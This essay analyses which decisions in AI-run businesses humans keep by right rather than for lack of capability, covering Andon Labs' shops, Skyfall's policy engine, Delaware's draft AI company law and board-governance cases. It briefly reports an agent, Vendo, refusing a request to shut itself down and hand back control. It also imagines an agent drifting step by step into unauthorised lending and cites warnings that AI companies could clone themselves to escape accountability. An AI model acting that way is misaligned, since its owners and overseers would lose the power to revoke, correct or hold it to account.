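# Which Decisions in AI-Run Organizations Should Stay with Humans by Right

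## Two reasons for keeping a decision from an AI

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little or no step-by-step human direction. An AI-run organization is an organization, or a unit of one, in which such agents make the day-to-day decisions. The people who set up these organizations usually keep some decisions from the agents, for different reasons.

Suppose an AI agent runs a small bookshop for its owner. It orders stock, sets prices and answers customers, but the owner does not allow it to do two things. It may not file the shop's taxes, because it makes mistakes with figures and the owner would have to pay for them. It also may not turn the bookshop into a phone-repair business, even if repairs would earn more, because the shop belongs to the owner, who has the right to choose what to do with it.

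The two cases differ in whether the reason for withholding the decision would remain if someone showed that the AI decides better than any available human. Once the agent files taxes more accurately than the owner or the owner's accountant, the owner has no reason but habit to keep the task. But the owner would still have the right to choose the shop's purpose, even badly, and even if the agent might pick a more profitable trade or one the owner would come to prefer. The owner reserves the taxes *for lack of capability*, which means that AI decides worse, or nobody can yet show that it decides well enough, and the reason lapses when that changes. The owner reserves the shop's purpose *by right*, which means that the authority to decide belongs to a person (in other cases to a public), even if an AI would decide better.

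Doubt about whether an AI can be trusted is a capability reason, because it concerns how the AI would decide and sufficient proof would remove it. An owner may accept that an agent is skilled and still fear that it pursues some aim of its own, or that a supplier could talk it into a bad contract. Such fears can be well founded, and the evidence to settle them may be many years away. A decision could therefore stay with humans for decades for capability reasons alone.

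The test requires a definition of "better", which is easy to give for taxes but hard for purposes. The tax code determines whether a tax return is right, whatever the owner thinks. A shop's purpose has no such outside standard, because the agent's performance is measured against the owner's aims. An AI might know the owner's deeper wishes better than the owner does, but that alone would not give it the right to choose the shop's purpose. A political scientist may likewise know which party would best serve a neighbour's interests, and nobody concludes that the scientist should cast the neighbour's ballot.

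In computing, the distinction goes back at least to Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, including judging and psychotherapy, whether or not they could. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask. McCarthy replied in a hostile review that using a program as a psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people. His only objection was that computer science was not yet up to it.

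Weizenbaum's case rested partly on capability. He argued that a computer cannot understand human concerns because it has not lived a human life, which is a claim about how well it would judge. He also wanted to keep machines entirely out of work that depends on respect and understanding between people, but this does not settle whether a right to a human judge would belong to the defendant, the public or the judges.

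### AI-run organizations in late 2026

The bookshop is invented, but businesses like it exist. Most are small experiments, and many belong to the firms that build the agents. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported that the startup Andon Labs began around mid-2025 with a vending machine at the AI company Anthropic, then moved on to shops and cafés, including a San Francisco shop run by Anthropic's model Claude. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said humans probably could not do much better with the vending machine.

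The company's Stockholm café, run by an agent called Mona on Google's Gemini model, has done less well. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to serve sandwiches. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona lost track of old orders once they dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. An owner who took ordering away from Mona for that reason would have no reason to withhold it after engineers had fixed the memory problem.

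In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform its businesses run on, to outside users as a research preview, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It then used Pion for a harder trial in which three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 and a bank account for each business and no human help allowed. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours, and that the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, lost an average of $89 per business without making a sale. One business listed on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page sold same-day funeral programs, made two sales and lost $503. Even in this trial, people had chosen the goal of making a profit and had set rules such as a ban on cold outreach to customers.

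Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, divides decisions more explicitly. In November 2026 it announced that Steve, its network of AI agents, was running three small digital businesses it had bought. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that one had more than doubled its monthly revenue, one was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to assess. Before Steve acts, software called a policy engine checks the proposed action against an ordered list of rules, some from the owner and others learned by the system. The action then runs automatically, runs with a notice to the owner, waits for approval or stops. For instance, an owner could let Steve issue refunds of up to $30 and require approval for anything larger. The owner also keeps control of the goals and permissions, including when Steve rewrites parts of its own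 code.

The same software enforces the refund limit and the owner's control of goals, but the reasons for them may differ. The $30 limit seems to be a precaution that the owner might well raise after a year of sound refunds, but that record would not entitle Steve to choose the goals.

Humans may also keep the same task for different reasons. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), Skyfall planned in July to leave humans only the tasks that law and regulation require of them: signing the papers for the purchase, opening the bank accounts and filing the taxes. The owner of the invented bookshop files the taxes because the agent makes errors, whereas a human at Skyfall would file them because the law requires it, however accurate the agent is. The test still applies to a legal duty, because one can ask why the law imposes it. Legislators may distrust a machine's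 arithmetic, or they may want a person to answer for the return. Better arithmetic would address only the first concern. Skyfall had also set the goal of doubling revenue within six months, a decision that does not appear in that list of human duties.

### Delegation, revocation and non-delegable decisions

Delegation means giving another the power to decide on one's behalf, usually while keeping the power to take it back. The delegate acts on behalf of a principal, who may be a person or a body. In the bookshop, the owner is the principal and the AI agent is the delegate. Skill alone does not make anyone a delegate. A brilliant stranger has no authority to order stock for the shop, even if the manager who has that authority is mediocre. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) similarly argues that a machine's outputs can gain authority through delegation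 and organizational rules even where the system has no human understanding of its role.

Delegating a decision becomes a permanent transfer if the principal cannot revoke it. Lichtenberg described a trial in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One of them asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Whether it should have refused depends on who was asking. A delegate should ignore a stranger's order to stop work, just as Vendo rejected a forged letter that presented a request as officially approved. But if Vendo refused the same order from its own principal, the principal could no longer revoke the delegation.

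A principal cannot hand over some decisions at all. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld supplied precise terms for this in "Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning" (1913), which separated several things that lawyers had all been calling "rights". A *power* is the ability to change a legal relation by one's own act. The owner of a bookshop, for example, can make it the buyer's by selling it. A *disability* is the absence of such a power. If a passer-by signs a paper selling the bookshop, the paper transfers nothing. The passer-by's disability corresponds to an *immunity* for the owner, who cannot lose the shop in that way.

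Hohfeld analysed the appointment of an agent as a grant of powers. The owner of the bookshop has the power to decide what the shop sells and a further power to confer that power on somebody else. A decision is *non-delegable* when its holder has the power to make it but lacks the power to confer that power on anyone else, however able the delegate. Hohfeld called this lack of power a disability. An attempt to delegate such a decision fails, and the supposed delegate's decision has no legal effect. A duty not to delegate is weaker. If a manager has promised the owner to approve all orders personally and lets an assistant do it, the manager has broken a promise, but the orders may still bind the shop.

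By this measure, the decision about the bookshop's purpose is reserved by right, but the owner can delegate it. The agent may not change the purpose because the owner has not given it that power, and the owner could do so at any time by telling the agent to trade in whatever it likes. By contrast, in English and American law, a person who holds someone's power of attorney generally cannot make a will for them, however good the attorney's judgment.

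On the usual American view, an AI agent holds no legal powers of its own. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Legally, then, a person who "delegates" to an AI is acting through a tool and bears the consequences. "Delegate" is still useful for describing who in fact makes a decision. Where a decision is non-delegable, the tool's output cannot replace the holder's own decision. Skyfall's "block" setting stops the software from acting, but does not determine whether the act would have counted in law.

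### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

Managers who divide work between people and AI agents often start from other considerations. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), for example, uses a matrix to sort decisions by ambiguity and risk. The briefing draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open. Risk covers the consequences of a wrong decision, including how hard it would be to reverse. Together the two scales give four types of decision, which the briefing illustrates with One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026.

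| Type | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts; a human process owner monitors patterns | Grouping customers for marketing campaigns |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within guardrails; humans handle exceptions | Acting for customers, such as upgrading a plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Humans and AI frame the task together; humans monitor | Generating campaign ideas and content |
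| Strategic | High | High | Human executives lead; AI supplies analysis and options | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

MIT CISR divides each decision into three parts: framing it (defining the problem and what counts as success), acting on it, and learning from the outcome. This lets people keep one part and give another to AI.

On this matrix, filing the bookshop's taxes is a consequential decision and changing its purpose is a strategic one, so a human would lead on the purpose. The owner wants that result, but the matrix's reason for it can stop applying. At One NZ, marketing teams review the customer groups that AI proposes, and may give it more autonomy as their confidence grows. The company has also gradually introduced more automation among its network agents, which belong to the strategic type. If better forecasts made the choice between books and phone repair clear,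 and a trial month made it easy to reverse, the shop's purpose would become a routine decision, suitable for automation. The owner could fairly object that ambiguity and risk were never the reason for keeping that decision.

One NZ's plan upgrades raise the same difficulty in a real company. The researchers treat whether an agent may upgrade a customer's plan as a matter of how clear the rules are and how serious an error would be. The company's leaders set the tolerance for risk, with a firm rule that they could never get a customer's price wrong. But the contract is partly the customer's, so an upgrade the customer had not agreed to would be an intrusion even if the price were correct and the customer saved money. One NZ's agents presumably act on request, but that condition comes from the customer's authority, which neither of the researchers' two scales measures.

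Other parts of the framework come closer to reservation by right. Framing includes naming the stakeholders and the criteria of success, which comes near to saying what a shop is for. One NZ also requires every agent it deploys to have a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes. But accountability differs from a right to decide. The company's chief financial officer answered for an agent that reconciles accounts, which does not mean that reconciling accounts belongs to humans by right. The matrix helps someone who already holds a decision judge how much of it to hand over. It leaves room for reservation by right only if the company has first established whose decision it is.

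### Four questions about a reservation

Four questions bring out what a reservation amounts to, whether it concerns a shop, a company board or an order to fire a weapon.

1. *Whose right is it?* The bookshop's purpose is the owner's to decide. Other rights belong to the person whom a decision affects, such as the customer with a phone contract, or to a public.
2. *May the holder waive it?* The owner may let the agent choose the shop's purpose, while a person making a will may not leave that to an attorney. Nor can the owner waive a right that belongs to a customer.
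3. *What does the human keep: the decision, a review or a veto?* A person who decides can choose any of the options. A reviewer examines what the AI has decided and may be able to change it. A veto allows only refusal, so its holder can keep formal authority, the recognized right to decide, while the agent that drafts every proposal gains much of the real authority, the effective control over the outcome.
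4. *Would it survive a better AI?* The answer can differ for parts of the same task. With a more accurate agent, the bookshop's owner would have no reason left to fill in the tax return, but might still have to answer for it.

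## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by AI

The owner of the invented bookshop keeps the choice of purpose by not giving it to the agent. A draft law in Delaware would write a similar limit on AI into a new kind of company. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered in the state, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). In 2025 a joint resolution directed the state's AI commission to design a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which selected firms test something new under supervision while the state lifts some of its rules. A law was still needed to create the sandbox, according to the state's news service (Delaware News, 2025).

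The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026, would create the *artificial intelligence company* (AIC). An AIC has an AI agent as its manager and a single *member*, roughly an owner.

The draft treats the AI manager as a legal agent of the company, not merely as its user's tool. Courts would presume that the agent knows whatever it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable results of its acts. They could then find that the company intended to do something even if no human did. This gives the agent no rights. The *operating agreement*, the contract that governs relations between the member and the company, also binds the agent, but only the company and the member may enforce it.

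### What the member decides and what the agent decides

| Decision | Member | AI agent | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the company | Yes | No | 81-201 |
| Change the statement of purpose | Yes | No | 81-202 |
| Designate a new AI agent as manager | Yes, within 30 days if there is none | No | 81-301 |
| Sue in the company's name | Yes | No | 81-702 |
| Dissolve the company | Yes | No | 81-601 |
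| Run the business | Only while there is no manager | Yes | 81-301 |
| Pay profits out to the member | Yes | Yes | 81-406 |

The member may also change the agent's structure, abilities and training. But under the draft, the member may not take part in daily business while the company has a manager. The operating agreement may not change the rule that the AI agent manages, and membership alone does not give anyone authority to act for the company. A member who dislikes the agent's prices can add instructions to the operating agreement, retrain the agent or replace it, but cannot become a co-manager.

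The draft gives the agent less power over lawsuits than its supporters have described. John Nay, who runs the AI compliance software company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that an AIC could sue and be sued "at the agent's direction". The principal drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, likewise told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file and defend lawsuits. But under section 81-702, only the member may bring a suit to enforce the company's rights. If a customer refuses to pay, the agent can send reminders and stop serving the customer, but only the member can sue. The agent could presumably defend a suit as part of running the business.

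It seems that a member could sign away the power to dissolve the company at will, because the draft does not include that power in its list of rules that an operating agreement may not override. The member would then lose the surest means of revoking the delegation. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, could still dissolve the company for cause, and the Secretary of State could order its dissolution during the trial period. Applicants to the sandbox must also swear that they are technically able to terminate the agent.

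### Purpose, capital and the liability shield

Every AIC must file a *statement of purpose*, a "reasonably detailed description" of the nature, purpose and scope of its business, and it has power to act only within that purpose. This revives an idea from the nineteenth century, when courts could treat a contract outside a company's stated purpose as void under the doctrine of *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). Modern Delaware law made the doctrine almost irrelevant by letting a corporation give its purpose as any lawful activity, which an AIC could probably not do.

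The operating agreement may not vary the purpose, so changing it requires a public filing signed by the member. The purpose also limits the member's protection from the company's debts. Normally only the company is liable for them, as in any limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form. But the member becomes liable after using the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or after causing or allowing business that the member "knew or should have known" was outside the purpose. Under that last exception, carelessness is enough to make the member liable. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez mention the exceptions for fraud, lawbreaking and lack of capital, but leave out the one for purpose.

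The draft makes it hard for a member to plead ignorance. The agent must document every action in a signed record, and the member may read any record the company keeps. In the sandbox, records include all of the agent's inputs and outputs, and the firm must keep them for at least two years after its participation ends. The draft does not specify how many of these records a careful member should read. An agent that acts thousands of times a day could drift into a new business without anyone noticing, even if its records fully document the change.

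To keep the shield, an AIC must also be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its business. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or near-cash. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and a company has assets of $400,000 and liabilities of $250,000. It passes the asset test because its assets exceed the $350,000 threshold. The agent may pay the member a little under $50,000 in profits if at least $100,000 in cash or near-cash remains and the company can still meet its debts.

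Now suppose that one of the company's vans injures someone and the company owes $500,000 that insurance doesn't cover. Its assets must now exceed $850,000, so it is more than $450,000 short. The draft obliges the member to add whatever capital is needed to keep the company adequately capitalized, and allows creditors to enforce that obligation. Read literally, this would make the member pay for the accident. But under another provision, being the member is not enough to make someone liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to reconcile the two provisions.

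Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the corporate-law professor Ann Lipton questions whether an AIC would protect its owners. Her doubt has some basis in the duty to add capital and in a clause that leaves members open to liability for their own conduct, which might include training an agent badly. By contrast, Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the liability shield is too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Baker's objection is strongest if courts read the capital duty narrowly, because an injured person could then recover only what the company held.

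### A delivery company that wants to lend

Suppose an LLC forms an AIC whose stated purpose is same-day parcel delivery for shops in Wilmington. Its customers are businesses because the draft allows an AIC to test its service only with "entities", a term that excludes individuals. After six months, the agent finds that many of the shops run short of cash before the holidays. It correctly calculates that lending to them would earn twice as much as delivering for them.

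The agent may propose a change to the company's purpose but may not make it. If it starts lending anyway, the company is acting beyond its powers, and the state can suspend the trial or seek the company's dissolution. A member who neither knew nor should have known about the loans keeps limited liability, but one who reads about them in a monthly report and does nothing loses it. Replying "go ahead" or writing loans into the operating agreement would not help, because either would leave the purpose unchanged and prove that the member knew.

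To approve the plan properly, the member must sign and file an amendment. During the trial, the sandbox committee must also approve each innovation on a separate application. It has 30 days to decide and may extend that once by up to 30 more. If lending requires a state licence, the committee can waive the requirement only with the consent of the agency that administers it. The member can therefore reject the agent's plan alone but needs the state's agreement to adopt it.

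The draft's exclusion of banking would probably not prevent the loans. The exclusion uses the definition in section 126 of Delaware's corporation law, which covers taking deposits but exempts companies that lend money. The agent could lend the company's own funds with approval, but it could not take the shops' savings as deposits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez list the exclusion among the scheme's protections, but Delaware's LLC law already applies the same exclusion to companies managed by people, so it isn't evidence that the drafters thought AI unfit to run a bank.

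A gradual change would be harder to catch than an open proposal. The agent might first let shops pay for deliveries after 30 days, which is credit but also normal for a delivery business. Then it might charge interest on late bills, and later advance cash against future orders. At some point the company would become a lender, although no single step clearly required an amendment. A vaguer statement of purpose would let the agent go further before it needs the member's signature.

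### How human the member must be

The draft's definition of the company allows the member to be either an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. But the sandbox rules allow only entities to apply and require the successful applicant to become the member, so every AIC in the trial would have another legal entity as its member.

A person can satisfy this rule by first forming an LLC, but the reserved decisions then belong to the LLC, and its own rules determine who makes them. Unlike a Delaware corporation, which must have human directors, an LLC does not need a board. The draft forbids an AIC from being the member of another AIC, which blocks the simplest chain of companies without people. However, it does not clearly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that becomes the member of a second AIC. The sandbox committee could reject such an application,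 but the text would not require it to.

The draft also does not address software that signs the company's filings on the member's behalf. The member must sign these filings, and whoever signs affirms their accuracy under penalty of perjury. An agent may sign for the member if the filing affirms the agent's authority, but "agent" here presumably means someone like a lawyer or an employee. If a court regarded the software as the member's instrument, its signature might count as the member's own. An AI could then choose the company's purpose and file the change, and the member would be responsible for the result.

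The draft does require humans in two roles. The company must give its registered agent, the local office that receives legal papers, the name of a *member representative*, who must be a living human. The registered agent must have a human officer who is generally present during business hours. These rules give a plaintiff someone to reach, but they do not require the representative to make the member's decisions.

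### Companies with no member at all

Some lawyers think software can already run an American company without any human owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a method in "Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC" (2014). A founder creates an LLC with an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program determines, then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. Bayern argues that the agreement stays in force because LLC statutes let operating agreements settle most matters. The program would then control the LLC, a legal person that can own property and make contracts, without being a legal person itself.

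The weak point is the founder's exit, because many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has gone without members for a set time, often 90 days. Bayern argued that under some of these statutes the operating agreement can override this rule. In "Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues" (2019), the lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that courts should not read the statutes that way. Lynn LoPucki took the possibility seriously in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018) and warned that such companies would suit criminals. Bayern's argument is about what the wording of the statutes permits, so whether it holds depends more on a court's ruling than on better AI.

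Daniel Gervais and John Nay brought the question to a wider audience in "Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law", a 2023 essay in *Science*. As Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez summarize it, the essay found that several states' laws do not clearly bar an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, had earlier said in GovTech's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* that an AI probably could not start a Delaware LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. The two views are compatible, since in Bayern's method a person starts the company and then leaves. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the clinic's work on a related route in Wyoming, where the law recognizes LLCs organized through blockchain software. The clinic has looked at whether an AI could be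 the managing member of one.

Delaware's draft prevents AICs from using Bayern's route. An AIC that loses its only member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change this. If that member is an individual who dies or goes bankrupt, the agent cannot keep running the company alone, even if the business is doing well. But the draft does not change the LLC statutes. If Bayern is right about any of them, a founder who wants a company without a human principal can still use an ordinary LLC.

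### The sponsors' case

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect AI agents to do business whether or not states approve, and think a ban would fail, so their case does not depend on AI managers being better than human ones. They argue that a legal identity would at least make an agent's conduct traceable and give injured people an entity to sue for damages. Without a way to operate accountably in the United States, they argue, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

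This is a good argument for having a named company with money and records, but a weaker one for shielding the member, because without the shield an injured person could sue the member as well as the company. Zeberkiewicz gave Spotlight Delaware a more practical reason, that the shield is the incentive for firms to enter the sandbox. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether firms would accept supervision without the shield. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not name any business that has gone offshore because there was no such law.

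Giving the company an identity also does not identify the software. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will have to distinguish between agents before it can hold anyone accountable for what they do. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports a warning from two researchers that such companies could escape accountability by cloning themselves. The draft offers a partial defence, since each AIC in the sandbox has its own name, member and registration number and cannot lawfully create another AIC without a new application. But the draft does not stop several AICs from running copies of the same agent, so dissolving one would not remove the software from the others.

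The people promoting the scheme also have a stake in it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme and that Nay's firm is helping to design it. The Secretary of State would also chair the sandbox's committee and appoint two of its ten voting members. Each AIC would pay the state $1,000 a year. Company taxes and fees already bring in about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI commission that a new kind of entity would be "a really huge benefit". These interests are a reason to want outside scrutiny, though they don't make the sponsors' argument wrong. The draft restricts that scrutiny by exempting records that firms submit from the state's freedom-of-information law and by barring applicants from appealing the committee's decisions. The committee would, however, have to publish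 a final report.

Quinn reported on 19 November 2026 that no one had introduced the bill, and *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies* (Clark, 2026) still treated it as a proposal on 1 December. State Representative Cyndie Romer expects legislators to take it up in 2027, when it will need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. James Comer, who chairs the U.S. House Oversight Committee, has asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and industry involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI schemes. If the bill passes, the sandbox will open within six months and last 30 months. Each test may take up to 24 months, and the act will expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it.

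### The four questions applied to an AIC's purpose

*Whose right is it?* The member has the right to set the company's purpose and may change it at any time without giving a reason. During the trial, the public shares in the decision through the committee. Outsiders who deal with the company also have an interest in it, because the law presumes they know what the public filing contains.

A member can give up the choice of the company's purpose by selling the whole interest, which passes the choice to the buyer. The member cannot transfer it to the AI agent through the operating agreement. Hohfeld's term for this lack of legal power is a "disability". But the draft does not make the choice clearly non-delegable, because someone else may sign the filing.

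The member keeps the decision and can choose a purpose the agent never suggested. The sandbox committee has something closer to a veto, and it can also attach conditions. If the member is a company, a human holds the member's power to decide only if that company's rules put a human in charge.

Under the draft, the member would still choose the company's purpose even if AI improved. No clause loosens this requirement as the agent's record improves, and the delivery company's agent needed the member's signature even though its calculation was right. The draft also defines an AI agent as software that pursues "specific, predetermined goals", which implies that someone else sets them. The sandbox's time limits, by contrast, are meant for gathering evidence, and Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move the AIC into permanent law if the tests go well. The member could also lose control of lawsuits, since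 the sponsors already describe suing as something the agent would direct.

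## Company boards and the requirement that directors be human

Delaware's draft law would let an AI agent manage a company for a single member. An ordinary Delaware corporation can have thousands of shareholders, who elect a board of directors to manage it. The board usually appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to run the business day to day. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions require every director to be a *natural person*, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal entity. An AI agent therefore cannot be a director, however well it would manage.

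If the owner of the bookshop turns it into a Delaware corporation and sells most of the shares to investors, the owner alone no longer decides what the shop is for. Section 141(a) gives management to the board unless the statute or the corporation's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise. Most charters define the corporation's purpose as any lawful activity, which the Delaware Code's *Title 8 Corporations* (2026) allows, so the directors could switch the shop from books to phone repair without asking the shareholders. Shareholders who object can sell their shares or elect other directors, and holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason.

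Shareholders do vote on changes to the corporation itself. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* covers changes to the charter, and its *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* covers selling or closing the company. The Code also requires a majority of the outstanding shares to approve a merger.

| Decision | Board | Shareholders |
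|---|---|---|
| Change the charter, including a stated purpose | Proposes | Approve, with a few exceptions such as a new name |
| Merge with another company | Proposes | Usually approve |
| Sell all or nearly all the assets | Sets the terms | Approve |
| Dissolve the company | Proposes, unless all shareholders consent in writing | Approve |
| Change the business within the stated purpose | Decides | No vote |
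| Choose the chief executive | Decides, unless the bylaws provide otherwise | No vote |

A board may delegate much of its work to a committee, but only directors can sit on one. In corporations formed since July 1996, a committee may not change the bylaws. It also may not approve or recommend anything that the law requires shareholders to vote on, except the election or removal of directors. These limits do not depend on how difficult the decision is or how able the committee's members are. A committee could approve a billion-dollar factory but could not change a bylaw about notices of meetings.

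### Britain and Germany

British law is looser about who may be a director. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, so the others can be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to require all directors to be human, with exceptions, but ministers had not brought that rule into force a decade later. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it could not be a director. But a company that relied on an AI for its decisions might serve as a director alongside a human.

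Section 173 of the same Act requires each director to exercise independent judgment. A director does not break this duty by following an agreement the company has properly made, or by acting as its constitution allows. Under the standard British articles, shareholders with three-quarters of the votes can instruct the directors, a power Delaware shareholders do not normally have.

In a German stock corporation, members of the management and supervisory boards must be natural persons. The management board runs the company on its own responsibility, and shareholders vote on management questions only if it asks them to. But shareholders holding at least three-quarters of the capital represented at the vote must approve any change to the company's purpose. The articles may raise that threshold but not lower it, so German shareholders have more control over a company's purpose than most Delaware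 shareholders do.

### Delegation and abdication

Directors cannot run a large business by themselves, so the law lets them delegate tasks but not give up their responsibility for management. Veasey (1996) explained the difference for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Grimes v. Donald*. DSC Communications, a telecommunications equipment maker, had made its chief executive, James Donald, responsible for general management. If Donald judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably, he could treat himself as dismissed and collect up to $20 million. C. L. Grimes, a shareholder, argued that this would deter the directors from overruling Donald and that they had therefore given up their responsibility for management.

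The court agreed that directors may not delegate duties at the heart of management, but it dismissed the suit because the DSC board could still set the company's strategy and pay Donald if he left. Veasey wrote that many decisions limit later ones, as when a board that has decided to make bricks is less free to make bottles. The trial judge had assumed that a contract could amount to abdication if it stopped a board from acting in practice, even if the board kept its formal powers, but $20 million was not enough to do that to a company of DSC's size.

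Two older cases help show how much directors may delegate. In *Rosenblatt v. Getty Oil* (1985), the court allowed directors to leave the valuation of oil and gas reserves to an independent appraiser as part of a merger. In *Abercrombie v. Davies* (1956), directors had agreed to vote as a block and to follow an outside arbitrator if they could not agree. The Court of Chancery refused to uphold the agreement because the directors had promised not to use their own judgment, however good the arbitrator's might be. A higher court reversed the decision on other grounds, but Delaware judges still use the Court of Chancery's test.

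Ken Moelis, founder of the investment bank Moelis & Company, obtained much wider control than Donald. The day before its shares began trading, the bank agreed that its board would need Moelis's written consent for eighteen kinds of action. Laster (2024), a judge of the Court of Chancery, found in *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* that these covered nearly everything a board does and that the company's board was "not really a board". The company objected that every contract limits a board, as when a lender restricts dividends. Laster replied that this agreement was about who governed the company, so most of its terms belonged in the charter.

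The Delaware General Assembly responded within months with *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which added section 122(18). The section lets a corporation promise its shareholders, in return for something of value, not to take certain actions without someone's consent. The legislators kept the *Grimes* rule for contracts that delegate authority to officers and agents. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had waited nearly ten years to sue. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court did not decide whether the agreement was valid.

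The delay mattered because the court classed the disputed terms as *voidable*, not *void*. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* that a company can ratify a voidable act, and a plaintiff can lose the right to challenge it by waiting. Neither is true of a void act. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*, the terms were voidable because the company could lawfully have adopted them in its charter. No charter can make a machine a Delaware director, so the election of an AI would presumably be void, and neither a unanimous shareholder vote nor the passage of time would make it valid.

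### A board that always follows its AI

Suppose the bookshop's five directors consult an AI agent every month and adopt its recommendation every time for three years. That record alone does not prove abdication. Laster noted that directors may freely choose to follow a chief executive's advice, which differs from being barred by contract from acting without someone else's consent. A court would need to know how the directors came to agree with the agent.

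If the directors had bound themselves to accept whatever the AI agent recommended, they would resemble the directors in *Abercrombie*, with the agent in the arbitrator's place. They also could not sign open-ended consents to its future proposals. Section 141(f) lets a director sign a written consent that takes effect up to 60 days later, and the director can revoke it before it takes effect.

The directors might instead remain free to refuse proposals but *rubber-stamp* them, approving each one without forming their own judgment. Their decisions would probably stand, but they might have broken their duty of care. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without reading the merger agreement. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, reports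 from officers and employees, or a carefully chosen expert. Since the expert must be a "person", directors would probably be safer if an officer checked the agent's analysis and presented it.

Even directors who broke the duty might owe no damages, because Delaware lets a company's charter remove that liability for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

The bookshop could also come to depend on the agent so heavily that the directors could not afford to refuse it. If the agent ran all the ordering, pricing and customer records, replacing it might close the shop for months. The board would keep its formal authority, as DSC's did, but using that authority could ruin a small company. The trial judge in *Grimes* foresaw a similar problem, in which a contract later disabled a board in a way that nobody could reasonably have expected at signing. The Supreme Court did not have to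 resolve that problem.

### AI directors, observers and chief executives

Birchall (2026) reports in *Bots in the boardroom* that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI system called SKAI to its board in 2025, and that SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. If the regulator is right, a resolution would presumably need enough human votes to pass without SKAI's.

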